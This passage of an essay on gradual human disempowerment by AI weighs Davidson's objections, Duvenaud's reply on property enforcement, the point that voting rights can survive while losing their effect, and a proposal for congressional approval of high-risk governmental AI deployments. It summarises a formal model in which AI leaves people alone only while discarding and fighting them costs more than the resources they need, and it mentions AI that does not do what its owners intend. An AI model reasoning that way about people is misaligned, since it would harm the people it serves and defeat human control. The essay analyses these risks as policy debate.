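Davidson worries about coups but is sceptical of gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own companies, land and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages and give the money to people. He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could ask a truthful AI for a warning. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its owners intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its owners intend.

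Davidson agrees that states could lose their reason to serve citizens whose work has no value, and that power could then pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. Those people would keep their influence, so humanity as a whole wouldn't be disempowered. For democracy, his concession matters more than his objection, because a country where a few dozen people can't be removed from power has lost its democratic checks, whether or not they still control their AI systems.

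Ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. When Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, why human ownership of AI wasn't a strong protection, Duvenaud agreed that such protections were a great idea. But property depends on a state to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives on dividends or public payments has nothing to fall back on if those stop. Formal titles can also outlast control, as when Britain passes laws in the name of a king who doesn't choose them. The example is limited, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and knew they were losing it.

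Others rely on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, accepts that such corporations might come to hold a great deal of wealth, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People will still have the legal right to do these things, and the Hungarian election shows that a legal right can be worth more than experts expect. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will keep the right to vote while it loses its effect, so the survival of that right doesn't rebut their argument.

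*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a more formal reply. In its model, institutions reliably protect people only while AI would lose more by doing without people and fighting them than the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 5 per cent of what AI can produce. If AI would lose 4 per cent by doing without them and another 3 per cent by fighting them, it does better by leaving them alone. If AI comes to depend on people less, so that the first loss falls to 1 per cent, the total is only 4 per cent and protection is no longer assured. The model therefore contains a threshold, but it assumes an AI that wants the resources and weighs the gains against the losses. An AI that cared about people, or obeyed a government that did, wouldn't behave this way.

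Davidson's remaining argument is that a slow problem gives people time to study it as it develops and to use AI to help solve it, and that they would have every reason to act if all of them were losing influence. This is right about losses people can see, such as lower wages or unemployment. But they won't be able to see how many officials would refuse an unlawful order, and in the second office everything looked fine until the fifty-first replacement.

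That makes it sensible to examine a system when a government adopts it instead of waiting for a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress require the executive to get its approval before using AI for certain high-risk purposes, because legislators can't foresee every design choice and shouldn't have to trust the executive's good faith. Under such a rule, someone would have to ask, before AI replaced any officials, what those officials could have refused to do. The rule would also depend on Congress being willing to refuse a president of its own party, which it seldom was in 2025.
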